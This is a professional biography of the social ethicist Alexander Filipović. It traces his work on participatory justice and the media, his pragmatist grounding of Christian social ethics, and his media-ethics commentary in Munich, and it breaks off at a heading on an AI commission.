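# Alexander Filipović: a professional biography

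## Where did Filipović study, and what was his doctorate about?

Alexander Filipović (born 1975) is a German Catholic social ethicist who works on media, technology and artificial intelligence. He has been professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna since February 2021. In October 2026 he also became dean of the university's Faculty of Catholic Theology. *Wien*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, gives his term as four years.

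His field, Christian social ethics, is the theological discipline that studies whether social structures and institutions are just. It deals more with whether the press law, the broadcasting system or the labour market treats people fairly than with whether one reporter may lie to get a story. Catholic social teaching, by contrast, is the church's official doctrine on social questions, which popes and bishops have set out since Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers. Christian social ethicists examine that doctrine critically and also draw on philosophy and the social sciences. The two are easy to confuse because the Bamberg chair where Filipović worked was called "Christian social teaching", an older German name for the academic subject. In a University of Vienna portrait of new professors, he describes social ethics as basic research in philosophy and theology combined with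 concrete proposals for shaping society.

German academic careers traditionally involve two qualifications, the doctorate and the Habilitation. For the doctorate, a candidate writes a dissertation, a faculty examines it, and the candidate normally has to publish it, so a 2006 thesis can appear as a 2007 book. The Habilitation comes later and usually requires a second thesis. With it, the faculty grants the right to teach a named subject independently, which traditionally opens the way to a professorship. Scholars can earn the two at different universities, as Filipović did. His doctorate is from Bamberg, in northern Bavaria. He moved to Münster in 2009 as a postdoctoral researcher and completed his Habilitation there in 2012, with a thesis on Christian social ethics and American pragmatism.

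### The Bamberg years

Filipović began studying Catholic theology, communication science and German studies at Bamberg in 1995. He finished in 2000 with a Magister Artium, the master's-level degree that German universities then awarded in the humanities. His thesis dealt with ethics and public relations from the standpoint of Christian social ethics, according to the CV on the University of Vienna's page *Prof. Dr. Alexander Filipović*.

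Scholarships paid for the first part of Filipović's doctoral work. His CV lists one from the Fazit Foundation in Frankfurt under 2001 and one from the German National Academic Foundation under 2002. The university's portrait of him lists only the second and dates it 2000 to 2002. In 2002 he took his first academic post, as a research assistant at the chair of Christian social teaching in Bamberg. The same year he became coordinator of the Netzwerk Medienethik, a forum where people from several disciplines discuss ethical questions about the media. He stayed at the Bamberg chair after the doctorate, until he moved to Münster in 2009.

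Younger social ethicists were discussing the subject of the dissertation at the time. In September 2002 they held a conference in Dortmund on the knowledge society, the idea that in modern society access to knowledge largely decides people's chances. In their report on the meeting, *Wissensgesellschaft. Herausforderungen für die Christliche Sozialethik*, Filipović and Kunze noted that social ethicists had so far taken up little of this debate. Outside the discipline, some writers hoped for more effective political participation and a less hierarchical society, while others warned of new social divisions and conflicts over distribution.

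Filipović's own paper at Dortmund was about trust. Drawing on systems theory, a branch of sociology that describes society in terms of communication and expectations, he treated social trust as a kind of expectation about the future. Trust makes a complex world easier to deal with, and people can correct it faster than other social norms. He therefore thought it a fitting response to the fragility of a society built on knowledge.

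Other speakers supplied ideas and terms that reappear in his later work. Sonja Sailer-Pfister, also from Bamberg, called for participatory justice and for an "option for the poor of the knowledge society", meaning people whom the change to such a society disadvantages or shuts out. Johannes Frühbauer of Augsburg spoke about unequal access to new media and unequal chances of learning to use them. The conference papers appeared in *Wissensgesellschaft* (2003), a volume that Filipović edited with his Bamberg colleague Axel Bernd Kunze. Its place of publication is Münster only because the publisher was there.

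### The dissertation and its prize

Bamberg's Faculty of Catholic Theology awarded Filipović his doctorate in 2006 with the top grade, summa cum laude. He published the dissertation in 2007 as *Öffentliche Kommunikation in der Wissensgesellschaft* ("Public Communication in the Knowledge Society"), subtitled "Social-ethical analyses". Public communication is communication open in principle to everyone, through journalism, broadcasting or online platforms.

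The book has 329 pages and is the second volume of a series on the ethics of education, with a foreword by the editorial team, Heimbach-Steins, Kruip and Kunze (2007). It fits an education series because Filipović regards the media as a place where adults go on learning after school. In an article of the same year, he cites two passages of the book that bear on this. In one, about fourteen pages long, he questions whether "transmission of knowledge" is a sound notion in media ethics. In the other, towards the end, he discusses popular media as enabling people to take part in society.

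The dissertation won the Bavarian Culture Prize, sponsored by the energy company E.ON Bayern, in 2006. Bayernwerk, as E.ON Bayern was later called, explained in *Kulturpreis Bayern 2015* (2015) that each university named its own winner from among its best graduates and doctoral students. The procedure may have been different in 2006, since a notice about another winner that year in the Technical University of Munich's magazine, TUM Mitteilungen (2006), mentions a jury. If it was the same, the prize is good evidence that Bamberg thought highly of the thesis, but weaker evidence of what other social ethicists thought of its argument.

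### What participatory justice asks of the media

Participatory justice (*Beteiligungsgerechtigkeit*) is the demand that everyone be able to take part in and contribute to social life. It goes further than a fair division of goods. By this standard, someone who receives enough money to live on but has no part in work, politics or public debate still suffers an injustice.

Filipović applied the idea to the media in the article *Neue Medienkompetenz und Beteiligungsgerechtigkeit* (2007), "New Media Competence and Participatory Justice", which began as a talk at the Nuremberg press club in November 2006. He refers readers to his dissertation for media ethics in the knowledge society, so the article presumably outlines the longer work. However, the argument described below comes from the thirteen-page article, not the 329-page dissertation.

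Filipović starts in 1970, when the journalist Dieter E. Zimmer welcomed the video recorder as a new medium and imagined people using cable networks to call up films, databases and the contents of books at home. He observes that pessimists responded to such new media by predicting the end of clubs, concerts, theatres and the press, while enthusiasts thought the technology was bound to promote democracy. He avoids both positions, because pessimists overlook the humane potential of the change and enthusiasts overlook its moral problems.

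Media ethics needs a different basis, which Filipović finds in the distinction between morality and ethics. Morality concerns what people consider binding for a good and just life. Ethics is the theory of morality, and people need it when they disagree about what is binding. A media ethicist therefore finds disputes about public communication, turns them into arguments that others can examine, moderates, and makes proposals.

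Filipović contrasts this with a "moralising scandal ethics", such as the uproar over the television show *Big Brother* and the fight over Benetton's shock advertisements. He does not dismiss these quarrels. The Benetton case led to what he calls a highly interesting judgment, in which Germany's Constitutional Court ranked freedom of communication above the law on unfair competition. But in his view, an ethicist who responds only to outrage always comes too late and soon sounds like a know-all to the public. He thinks it is better to apply the approach of social ethics to the media and study structures that no single person is responsible for but that people can change. These include media law, the broadcasting system, the roles society expects journalists and readers to play, and the things people need before they can communicate, such as money and media competence.

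The problem then arises from two changes in the media. One is that people increasingly have to assemble their own media content, a selection that an editor or programme director used to make. In 2007 the evidence was podcasts, YouTube and news feeds, which let a reader take politics from one newspaper and sport from another. Filipović sees real freedom in this change, but he insists that people cannot use it without help. Somebody has to teach them to choose well and to work the devices. Part of the population is also short of the money for devices and the prior understanding that the content requires.

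The other change is the flood of information. Filipović recalls learning that his hairdresser, a 30-year-old woman, knew of no computer with internet access that she could use. The anecdote doesn't show how common this is, but it illustrates his point that people who search online out of habit easily forget that others have no access.

His argument now requires the concept of the knowledge society, which he defines more narrowly than usual. He argues that present-day society is new in how it handles knowledge, not in having more of it, since people in the nineteenth century also knew more than people in the eighteenth. People must now be ready at any time to revise their expectations and learn again, so learning no longer ends with school. This echoes his earlier Dortmund paper, where he valued trust for being quick to correct.

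Filipović argues that taking part in the knowledge society in any form requires access to certain kinds of knowledge or, more exactly, the ability to keep renewing what one knows. That ability is very unevenly distributed. People who lack it may find no place in the labour market, or may make poor decisions about food, health or bringing up children. He thinks ignorance excludes people far more severely now than it did a hundred years ago. Much of this knowledge reaches people through ordinary media use, including television and the daily paper. How well people can use the media therefore affects whether they can take part in society, and fair chances of participation become a standard for judging the media.

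The weakest step in Filipović's argument is the move from inequality to injustice. He writes that ethics perceives these inequalities as injustices, but many inequalities are not unjust, and he gives no separate argument for why this one is. The missing premise has to come from participatory justice, which holds that everyone has a claim to take part, so a society that makes participation depend on learning owes its members the means to learn. The rest follows fairly easily for readers who accept that claim, but the article contains little to persuade those who think society owes people only equal legal freedom or a minimum income.

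Filipović argues that justice mainly requires a large effort to build media competence, so that everyone can use the media for learning in any situation in life. Children, the elderly, people with reading or language difficulties, the poorly educated and the long-term unemployed should come first. On this view, media policy is partly social policy. He wants courses for future media professionals to include the psychology of learning, some pedagogy and practice in ethical thinking. He also wants teachers in schools and universities to stop railing against the media's low standards and show pupils and adults how to learn with them. Public broadcasters, he says, should offer good programmes that suit the new habits from the start, rather than chasing the trend later.

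He is equally definite that he is not calling for more educational television and does not want to turn every journalist into a teacher or sort content into good and harmful. The last point is in tension with his wish for high-quality programmes from public broadcasters, since somebody has to decide what counts as quality. His standard is how far people can use a medium to acquire knowledge. A popular show may meet that standard better than a worthy one, but applying it still means judging content.

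Filipović's demands also don't address all the causes he identifies. He names the price of devices as a cause of exclusion, and the hairdresser's problem was that she had no connection. But the demands at the end are nearly all about learning, and none of them would have got her online. He sees the task as above all one for education policy, which suits a dissertation in an education series but leaves the economic half of the problem mostly unaddressed.

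Filipović turns to theology late in the article and makes only modest claims for it. He writes that a Christian media ethicist has no exclusive norms to offer. Faith provides a particular motive to fight for a just media system, along with the "preferential option for the poor", the biblically grounded principle that the situation of the worst-off comes first. That principle explains his list of groups to help before others. Because the norms aren't exclusive to Christians, a reader without religious belief can accept the whole argument, which is useful to someone who wants to advise on public policy. Filipović returned to participatory justice in essays that he collected in 2026. His thesis at Münster was about the foundations of the discipline, which include the question of how a Christian ethic should justify its norms.

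## What did he work on at Münster?

Filipović worked at Münster's Institute for Christian Social Sciences, part of the Faculty of Catholic Theology. Joseph Höffner, later a cardinal, founded the institute in 1951. Marianne Heimbach-Steins became its director in October 2009. She also held the Bamberg chair of Christian social teaching, according to RelBib's library record *Heimbach-Steins, Marianne 1959-*. When Filipović left in 2013, the institute wrote in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht* (2013), that he and Heimbach-Steins had worked together for far longer than their four years at Münster.

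He was an assistant with a fixed-term civil-service rank, *akademischer Rat auf Zeit*. Besides research and teaching, he ran the institute's yearbook, the *Jahrbuch für Christliche Sozialwissenschaften*. The University of Vienna calls him its editor from 2009 to 2013, but Heimbach-Steins was the editor and Filipović the managing editor, for volumes 51 (2010) to 54 (2013). They include *Ethik der Arbeitsgesellschaft* (2011), on work and the influence of Leo XIII's encyclical, and volumes on longer lives (2012) and democracy (2013). In December 2011 several contributors to the 2012 volume met for a study day to try out in person the exchange between social scientists and ethicists planned for the book.

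Filipović also continued to work on media ethics. Journalists asked him about WikiLeaks, the affair over the German president Christian Wulff and the trial of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik. But he devoted his research mainly to his Habilitation thesis, according to the institute's *Tätigkeitsbericht* (2012). He submitted it in early July 2012, and the faculty completed the procedure in the following winter semester. The book appeared in 2015 as *Erfahrung – Vernunft – Praxis* ("Experience – Reason – Practice"). Its subtitle describes it as a conversation between Christian social ethics and philosophical pragmatism.

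### Why a theologian turned to pragmatism

Pragmatism is the American tradition of Charles S. Peirce, William James, George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, which tests ideas by their consequences for action. It began in a discussion club in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the early 1870s. In everyday German, a pragmatist is someone who gives up ideals for whatever is feasible, which is partly why the philosophy long had a bad reputation in Germany. Max Horkheimer, who encountered it in exile in the United States, took it for a crude and typically American doctrine of usefulness. Filipović (2015) rejects this reading in *Pragmatistische Grundlegung Christlicher Sozialethik?*, because pragmatists wanted to improve social institutions and had clear reservations about mere feasibility.

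Catholic social ethicists had long relied on natural law, the doctrine that reason can derive moral norms from human nature or the order of being. From about the 1980s they moved away from its simpler versions and needed another moral philosophy. They tried Habermas, Rawls, Nussbaum, communitarianism and others. Filipović observes that a theory usually appealed to them because it seemed compatible with Christian convictions. He adds to the list himself, but writes wryly that one may doubt the point of such work while the discipline is dying out, and that it may be part of its last struggle.

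The thesis begins with three existing approaches. *Von moralischer Erfahrung und verwirklichter Freiheit* (Honnacker, 2016), the fullest review of the book, explains that each responds to a problem of the discipline: what makes it Christian, how it can speak to a pluralist society, and how it can be of practical use in politics.

Dietmar Mieth, who deals with the Christian element, finds the source of moral life in rationally examined experience. He argues that since the ethical is a dimension of reality, a moralist has to investigate the facts and then look for reasons that anyone can follow. In his view, Christians have no moral experiences that are closed to others. Their faith offers models that strengthen and clarify moral insights, so it contributes motivation rather than justification. Filipović had taken the same view in his 2007 article on media competence.

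Hans-Joachim Höhn deals with pluralism. He thinks that arguments from the order of being no longer work in a modern society, and he replaces them with discourse ethics, which justifies norms by reconstructing what people must already accept to argue meaningfully. This gives him a defence against relativism that doesn't rest on a metaphysical worldview. Christianity then supplies a goal by keeping in view what could be, which encourages resistance to inhumane conditions that others accept as given.

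The capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which asks what people are actually able to do and be, is of practical use. Filipović values it for combining a universal claim about human beings with attention to particular circumstances, within a liberal framework. He thinks Christian social ethics needs the same combination to cope with pluralism.

### What he takes from Peirce, James, Mead and Dewey

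None of the four wrote a large systematic moral philosophy, so Filipović had to assemble their ethics from scattered texts. Honnacker counts that reconstruction among the book's merits.

Filipović takes from Peirce the idea that inquiry is already a moral activity, because researchers have to control themselves, stay critical and submit their beliefs to a community that can check them. Peirce's pragmatic maxim is to clarify a thought by asking what practical consequences it would have. If moral ideas also get their meaning from possible actions, nobody can fix their content once and for all without regard to society, culture and history.

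In an 1891 essay, James argues that a moral rule binds because some existing person demands something. Neither a fixed account of human nature nor a purely formal argument can create an obligation without such a demand. Demands conflict, so people have to weigh them and look for an arrangement that accommodates as many as possible. No arrangement is final, and people whose claims have no place in the prevailing ideals drive moral change by pushing for a better one.

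Suppose a town closes the counter where residents applied for benefits and moves the service online. The council acts on ideals that most residents share, such as thrift and speed. Then people without internet access demand another way to apply. On James's account, their demand itself creates an obligation, and they needn't first prove that human nature includes a right to apply in person. The council must still weigh their demand against the taxpayers' demand for low costs. It might put a staffed terminal in the library and check who still can't apply. Anyone left out has grounds for a new complaint, and the council has to try again. Residents content with the online service would have had little reason to look for the problem.

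This supplies an argument that was missing in 2007, when Filipović moved from unequal access to injustice without much explanation. On this argument, excluded people have a claim because they make one. But small children and people who have given up asking make no claims, so somebody has to speak for them or help them to speak. Some people also demand that others be kept out. James can reply that such a demand usually defeats more claims than it satisfies, though this reply is weak where a large majority wants to exclude a few. People therefore have to be able to participate before claims are weighed, or the weighing will favour those who are already heard.

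Mead adds that a serious moral conflict unsettles the identity of whoever has to judge it. To resolve it, the person has to fit competing ideals together again, and develops morally by doing so. Mead extends this to society, because people who work through conflicts with others have to look beyond their own group.

Dewey treats moral judgment as inquiry with the same logic as the empirical sciences. People face a problem, try a remedy and check whether it brought a specific improvement. That rules out ultimate principles from which a moralist could deduce the answer. It also means moral conflicts rarely have simple or even certain answers.

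Filipović then compares three recent philosophers who took up pragmatist ideas. Richard Rorty gave up on justifying morality and hoped for solidarity among people who recognise one another as fellow human beings. Hilary Putnam kept a kind of moral objectivity that leaves room for pluralism. Habermas, who is only partly a pragmatist, separated the truth of factual statements from the rightness of norms. The comparison shows that someone can accept much of pragmatism and still try to justify morality, unlike Rorty.

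### Experience, reason and practice

Filipović organises the constructive part of the thesis around the concepts in its title. *Experience*, in the pragmatist sense, includes both what happens to people and what they do about it. The concept attracts him because facts and values, ethics and knowledge, and religion and science seem to belong together in it. Poor people, for example, already experience their situation as humiliating or unfair, so a social ethicist who studies poverty would not collect the facts first and add a moral verdict afterwards.

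*Reason* keeps this from becoming an appeal to whatever people happen to feel. Pragmatists admit that everyone reasons from a particular place and time, but they don't conclude that one opinion is as good as another. Honnacker describes the result as a critical position that avoids both fundamentalism and postmodern scepticism. Whether anyone can hold that middle position is a large philosophical question that a thesis in theology was unlikely to settle.

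*Practice* contributes an idea of freedom. In his 2015 article Filipović recalls a diary entry of April 1870, in which James, at the end of a long mental crisis, resolved that his first act of free will would be to believe in free will. Freedom in this sense becomes real only when people use it. Dewey adds that people can develop their abilities only in rich association with others. If that is right, this description of freedom carries a moral demand, because a society that leaves some people no occasion to act with others makes them less free, even if the law gives them the same liberties as everyone else.

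Filipović finds a forerunner within Catholic social teaching. The Jesuit Hermann-Josef Wallraff (1913–1995), an economist who taught in Frankfurt, described that teaching in 1965 as a structure of "open sentences". He thought the church should defend basic rights and say no when someone violates them. Beyond that, the people involved have to find the best solution, because only they know all the circumstances. In 1974 Wallraff used the phrase "value-conscious pragmatism", though he worried that it made social teaching sound like a promotional strategy. He didn't draw on the American philosophers, which matters to Filipović because it shows that the discipline already had the intuition that pragmatism puts into words.

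### Ethics, social theory and political theory

The thesis was meant as part of a larger project to give Christian social ethics a single foundation in pragmatism. In Filipović's model, the discipline combines ethics, which examines the good and just life; social theory, which examines how society works; and political theory, which examines how a community regulates its affairs. In 2015 he conceded that the project had not succeeded in one go and that the foundation existed only for moral philosophy. His 2009 article on democracy and social cohesion was a preliminary study for the political part.

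He returned to the plan in *Christliche Sozialethik und der Primat der Praxis* (2022), which he wrote in Vienna for the Münster yearbook. His reasons were partly institutional. Christian social ethicists work on business, media, migration, the welfare state and much else, and Filipović fears that such a varied subject may disappear from theology faculties or become an appendix to general theological ethics. He sees integration as the discipline's identity. In the model, every question involves all the fields, and the discipline needs no others. A new law on social benefits, for instance, raises questions about who is poor and why, what the state may regulate, and what people owe one another.

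One objection is that sociology already covers politics, because politics is part of society. Filipović replies by citing Hannah Arendt's warning that the social tends to crowd out the political. An ethicist who wants to improve society has to ask which rules are legitimate, a question that a sociologist studying a parliament can leave aside. Filipović is less firm about pragmatism than about the model. He presents pragmatism as evidence that integration can succeed and allows that others may achieve it differently.

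The article's main contribution is to social theory. Filipović complains that social ethicists seldom justify their choice of sociological theory, although every theory includes moral assumptions. Many sociologists after 1950, for example, assumed that individuals maximise their own benefit, and then had to explain how social order was possible. An ethicist who adopts such a theory also accepts its view of people.

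Pragmatists start with action instead. In 1896 Dewey argued that stimulus, purpose and response shape one another while a person acts, and that people notice them as separate only when the action meets resistance. He was rejecting the model in which a stimulus arrives, the mind processes it and a response follows. Dewey said too little here about other people. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley partly filled this gap by claiming that human beings are receptive to one another from the start and have access to one another's feelings. Mead combined the two lines of thought, arguing that people come to understand themselves through what they do with others, so neither the isolated individual nor the social structure comes first. This is one meaning of the "primacy of practice".

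Filipović also takes a standard for reform from Dewey, as interpreted by the philosopher Axel Honneth. A change is an improvement when it removes barriers to free communication among people trying to solve their common problems. By this standard, exclusion harms everyone as well as the excluded, because the group loses knowledge and ideas it needs. At the benefits office, the people who can't apply know things about the online system that its designers don't. This gives Filipović's older demand for participation a second justification that doesn't depend on sympathy for the excluded.

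The researcher's role also changes. Once people start using a sociologist's term such as "risk society", it alters the behaviour it was meant to describe, so researchers take part in society whether they intend to or not. Filipović points to Chicago, where Robert Park made newspaper reporting a method of sociology. In 1889 Jane Addams opened Hull House there, a neighbourhood centre where middle-class and working-class people lived and learned together. It was meant to make poor residents better able to help themselves. Addams worked closely with Dewey and Mead.

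Filipović calls these remarks exploratory, and they outline the subject more than they offer a finished theory. His work in political theory, the remaining field, still relies largely on the 2009 study. He reprinted both articles in his 2026 essay collection.

### Can theology take on pragmatism?

Honnacker judges that Filipović has shown that pragmatism can be joined to Christian social ethics without forcing the fit or secretly changing the direction of that ethics. But she thinks the consequences may reach beyond social ethics. James was friendly to religion but sharply critical of theology, and he rejected metaphysical principles claimed to be known before all experience, including those of materialists. Dewey, in *A Common Faith*, called for a fundamental change in how people think about religion and the church. A theologian who adopts their method may therefore have to reformulate theology's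 own principles. Lukas Ohly also reviewed the book in *Alexander Filipovic* (2016), a three-page piece in the *Theologische Literaturzeitung*, a Protestant publisher's journal.

Filipović said in 2015 that a pragmatist turn would help the discipline forward without overturning it. Wallraff supports him as far as the method of social ethics goes. Filipović also accepts much of the criticism, writing that neither natural law nor dogma helps when people want proposals that are both principled and workable. He suggests, with explicit caution, that pragmatism rightly understood would be the philosophy of Pope Francis's pontificate, because Francis started from present suffering without giving up moral demands. None of this directly answers James's and Dewey's objections to theology.

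The 2022 article contains a fuller reply. Theology enters the model as theological ethics, which still has to justify norms in ways that others can follow, and as the horizon within which a Christian brings the fields together. It is not a fourth field. Christian practice can then help to clarify moral, social and political problems, as it does in liberation theology. On this view, Christian norms have to become visible in particular practices, and an ethicist can't simply apply the social principles of Catholic teaching as criteria. Filipović admits that the concepts of Christian practice he uses come from outside pragmatism and need examination themselves.

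Another difficulty is that a parish, a ministry or a newsroom may work smoothly and still treat people unjustly, and someone who looks for norms in existing practice may miss the injustice. In a footnote Filipović grants that pragmatism can have uncritical tendencies, although he thinks critics often exaggerate them. He proposes using experience and reason to criticize practice, and giving weight to a theological interpretation of reality. Experience and reason are pragmatist resources, and Dewey's test of free communication would already catch many injustices. The theological interpretation is harder to reconcile with pragmatism. If it corrects practice from outside, practice is no longer primary, and if it has to prove itself in practice like any other idea, theologians face the revision that Honnacker describes.

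## What did he do as professor of media ethics in Munich?

In September 2013 Filipović became professor of media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy (Hochschule für Philosophie München), a state-recognised college run by the Jesuits. The post was a new professorship, funded by donors and at first set up for only five years. In its advertisement, *Professur für Medienethik*, the college asked for someone to develop media ethics with a philosophical focus and to cooperate with people who work in the media. Applicants had to have studied philosophy and needed a doctorate and a Habilitation or equivalent. Filipović's degree was in other subjects, so the best evidence that he was also a philosopher was presumably his thesis on pragmatism, which he submitted four months before the closing date of 5 November 2012.

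Markus Schächter, who for many years headed ZDF, a national public television broadcaster, helped initiate the chair. He wanted it to become a centre of expertise on a subject he thought still got too little attention, according to the Hochschule für Philosophie München's *Erster Professor für Medienethik-Lehrstuhl ernannt* (2013). The college's president, Johannes Wallacher, said the chair should ask critical questions, name problems and develop solutions. Its holder was to do systematic research and discuss it with students, journalists and people who run media organisations.

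The Hochschule für Philosophie München called his chair the first in Germany for media ethics with a philosophical focus. Five years later, its *Münchner Medienethiker Filipović wird in Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“ berufen* (2018) omitted the philosophical focus and made the broader claim that it was the first chair of media ethics.

### Courses, a research centre and a journal

In 2007 Filipović had wanted future media professionals to practise ethical thinking during their training. In Munich he offered this to people who already had jobs, through two part-time programmes advertised in *Medienethik studieren*, an undated flyer from the Hochschule für Philosophie München. One was a master's degree in ethics with a focus on media ethics. It took four to eight semesters, cost 9,600 euros and required a first degree and at least a year of relevant work. The other led to an ungraded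 certificate after two or three semesters and cost 2,880 euros. About half of each programme dealt specifically with media ethics, and the rest included philosophical foundations. The courses covered journalism, public relations and advertising, entertainment, and the development of software, apps and AI devices.

Filipović was also one of the two founding directors of the Centre for Ethics of the Media and the Digital Society (zem::dg), with Klaus-Dieter Altmeppen, a journalism researcher at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. Their two institutions set up the centre with Munich's Catholic university of applied sciences. The Munich college dates Filipović's leadership of the centre from 2016, while other accounts give 2017. The partners announced the centre in November 2016, which may explain the difference. Its publications include Jacobs (2019), *Livestreaming nach Gewalttaten*,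 a study of the ethical limits of live reporting after violent attacks.

He also continued to coordinate the Netzwerk Medienethik, as he had since his time in Bamberg. The network has been active since 1997, and its members come from both the media and universities.

Before he moved to Munich, Filipović was a co-editor of *Communicatio Socialis*, a journal for media ethics and communication in church and society. In 2015, when he edited it with Altmeppen and Andreas Büsch, the journal published an issue with articles on the accusation that journalists belong to a "lying press", on reporting about the anti-Islam Pegida movement, and on Twitter messages after the Boston Marathon bombing. By 2019, when the journal published *Medien(selbst)kritik*, only Altmeppen and Filipović remained as editors. The journal also ran a series on the basic concepts of the field, which began with Filipović's article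 on the distinction between morality and ethics. He had based his 2007 argument about media competence on the same distinction.

Filipović advised the media commission of the German Bishops' Conference from 2011 to 2021, according to the University of Vienna's *Persönliches Profil*. He therefore began the role in Münster and kept it throughout his time in Munich. He was a consultant, so the bishops' statements on the media are not evidence of his own views.

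### News without editors

In a July 2016 interview with the newspaper *taz*, Filipović discussed the lorry attack on a crowd in Nice on 14 July and the shooting in Munich eight days later, in which a gunman killed nine people. He said that people had turned on their cameras and very quickly spread images, videos and false information, and that nobody was acting as an editor for this kind of public communication. He called the result the "post-editorial society".

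The term plays on the "editorial society", the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen's utopian idea of a society in which everyone handles information as carefully as a good journalist does. In his 2018 book *Die große Gereiztheit* ("The Great Irritability"), Pörksen describes the opposite, a public in which almost anyone can intensify the latest excitement, so conflicts escalate quickly and persist.

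An editorial office normally checks whether a report is true, considers whom it might harm and decides whether to publish it. When a witness posts a video directly, that work falls to the witness and to everyone who shares the video. Filipović concludes that everyone who wants to use information responsibly now needs to know how to check and interpret it, skills that only journalists used to need. In 2007 he had worried about readers who had to choose their own content, and by 2016 many of those readers were also publishing.

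"Post-editorial" is slightly misleading, though. Newsrooms still exist, and having editors does not guarantee restraint. After the attack on the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, professional media distributed an amateur video of a policeman's murder, and the policeman's brother publicly accused them of cruelty. Social media platforms also select content, because their ranking software largely determines which videos people see. Filipović had already asked in a 2013 article whether algorithms threaten the freedom of public communication. The main thing missing in Nice and Munich was checking before publication. Better media education might help with that, but probably less among frightened people who think a gunman is nearby.

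### Pictures of suffering

Filipović thinks different rules apply to images and texts. He explained why to *Spiegel Online* in September 2015, after newspapers had printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who drowned when his family tried to cross the Mediterranean. He said that people remember images much more quickly than texts, and that an iconic picture of a child stays with them for years, even though a book may tell them more about the different sides of a situation.

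In August 2016 Filipović told the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the photograph of Omran Daqneesh, a boy injured in an air strike on Aleppo, could achieve a great deal because it gave suffering a face, increased public pressure and might push politicians to act. Such an effect can be a reason to publish a photograph, but it also calls for care, since the public may remember a child only by the worst moment of his life, and he had no say in it.

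The German Press Council (Presserat), the industry's self-regulatory body, received 19 complaints about the German press's use of the Kurdi photographs and rejected them all. It explained in *Totes Flüchtlingskind am Strand ein Dokument der Zeitgeschichte* that the pictures were neither unduly sensational nor degrading. It found that they stood for the dangers refugees face, and that there was a public interest in documenting the consequences of war, people-smuggling and the sea crossing. The council mainly considered what the photographs document, whereas Filipović was talking about their effect on viewers. An editor may need both considerations, for instance to decide that a picture belongs in the paper but not on the front page.

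*Charlie Hebdo* then printed a cartoon of the dead boy with the caption "so close to the finish". In an interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Filipović defended satire that plays with the limits of what people may say in public. He also complained that many people equate moral reasoning with political correctness, which he considers entirely different. He advised readers to study the drawing in detail, post nothing for two days and think about what it might illustrate. Waiting would replace some of the delay that an editorial office used to provide.

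Newspaper interviews leave little room for argument, and an editor could agree with all these remarks and still not know which photographs to print. Eggers (2021), in *Medienethik*, similarly complains that media ethicists in general rarely answer concrete moral problems and seldom offer theories from which others could derive answers. It is fair to judge the chair by this standard, because its president wanted it to develop solutions.

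### Entertainment and human dignity

Filipović comes closer to a usable criterion in *Unterhaltung* (2018), an article on entertainment that he wrote with Annika Franzetti, who taught journalism at Eichstätt. The article traces the dispute over entertainment back to two French writers. Montaigne thought distraction gives overburdened people rest and comfort, while Pascal thought the theatre harmful because it draws people away from themselves. Later critics such as Theodor Adorno and Neil Postman are closer to Pascal, and ethicists who want to say anything good about entertainment still meet broad rejection.

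The two authors consider entertainment neither suspect nor justified in itself. Studies of television have found that it relieves people of work and routine for a while and can help them find their way in social situations or feel empathy. The opposite of entertainment is boredom, not information, because news can entertain and a show can inform. It therefore makes little sense to condemn all entertainment, and the authors look for a standard by which to judge particular programmes.

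They choose human dignity. Their example is *Dschungelcamp*, the German jungle reality show in which contestants submit to constant observation and disgusting tasks. The law allows adults to do this voluntarily, but an ethicist may still conclude that the programme plays with human dignity or even threatens it, which would make it morally unacceptable. They criticise the use of people and their fates to entertain others, and they apply the same standard to reporting on celebrities.

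A contestant could reply that she knows the show and agreed to take part. Filipović and Franzetti accept this legally, but they say little about why her consent doesn't also settle the moral question. The most plausible answer is probably that producers remain responsible for what they stage, whatever she has signed. The criterion also helps with the photographs of Alan Kurdi. Newspapers used his fate too, and he could not consent, but they could at least claim to be informing people about the danger that killed him.

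### A defence of public broadcasting

German public broadcasters depend on a contribution that people must pay whether or not they watch or listen. In 2019 Filipović defended public broadcasting at length in *Öffentlichkeitsbegriff und Gemeinwohlrelevanz des öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunks*, published in the Münster yearbook he had once managed.

Filipović first argues that society may expect all media to keep the general interest in view in their work and to help it work out what that interest is, through reporting, commentary and room for opposing opinions. Society does not expect this help from companies in other industries. He sees it as the reason journalists have a right to refuse to testify.

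Public broadcasters must also each offer a varied and balanced programme, whereas private broadcasters only have to provide variety as a group. In 1986, the Constitutional Court held that the law could demand less of private channels because the public ones provide the basic service. On this reasoning, a government that cut back public broadcasting would have to demand more of private companies.

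Filipović gives particular weight to integration, the media's task of holding a diverse society together. Some want to drop this demand because researchers cannot reliably measure whether the media meet it. He replies, following the communication scholar Otfried Jarren, that people can have good reasons for a demand even if they can't measure the result. He concedes that the demand is rather thin, since it only requires the media to represent society's debates. But he sees few values beyond those of the constitution that everyone in a plural society could be required to share.

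The reply justifies asking broadcasters to integrate society, but it doesn't show that they do. That matters to people who pay for channels they never use. Filipović argues that funding should follow the broadcasters' mandate, and that audience figures and willingness to pay don't fully measure their public value. Someone could agree with him and still ask what the money achieves. His best answer is a demanding form of accountability, in which broadcasters ask different groups what they need and discuss with them how to provide it. He also recalls a mid-1990s proposal, never carried out, for a media equivalent of Germany's consumer-testing foundation.

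Filipović criticises how public broadcasting works, although a former head of ZDF helped to create his chair. He objects that politicians make the rules for broadcasters whose journalists are supposed to scrutinise politicians, and that the parties have too much weight on the supervisory bodies. The Constitutional Court criticised ZDF for the parties' influence in 2014. He also warns that broadcasters lose legitimacy when young people turn away from scheduled programmes and find poor podcasts and online video instead. The far-right party AfD wants to abolish the compulsory contribution. He thinks the slogan "lying press" reflects real frustration about how the media select and present information.

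Broadcasters are also in conflict with newspaper publishers. The law at the time barred broadcasters from putting newspaper-like articles online, although services such as Google News relied on text to find and display content. Filipović suggests going well beyond the existing websites and creating a European public digital platform with high-quality journalism, as a counterweight to Facebook and YouTube. He raises the idea only in his conclusion and does not explain who would run the platform or how it would attract people used to its commercial rivals.

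### The parliamentary commission on AI

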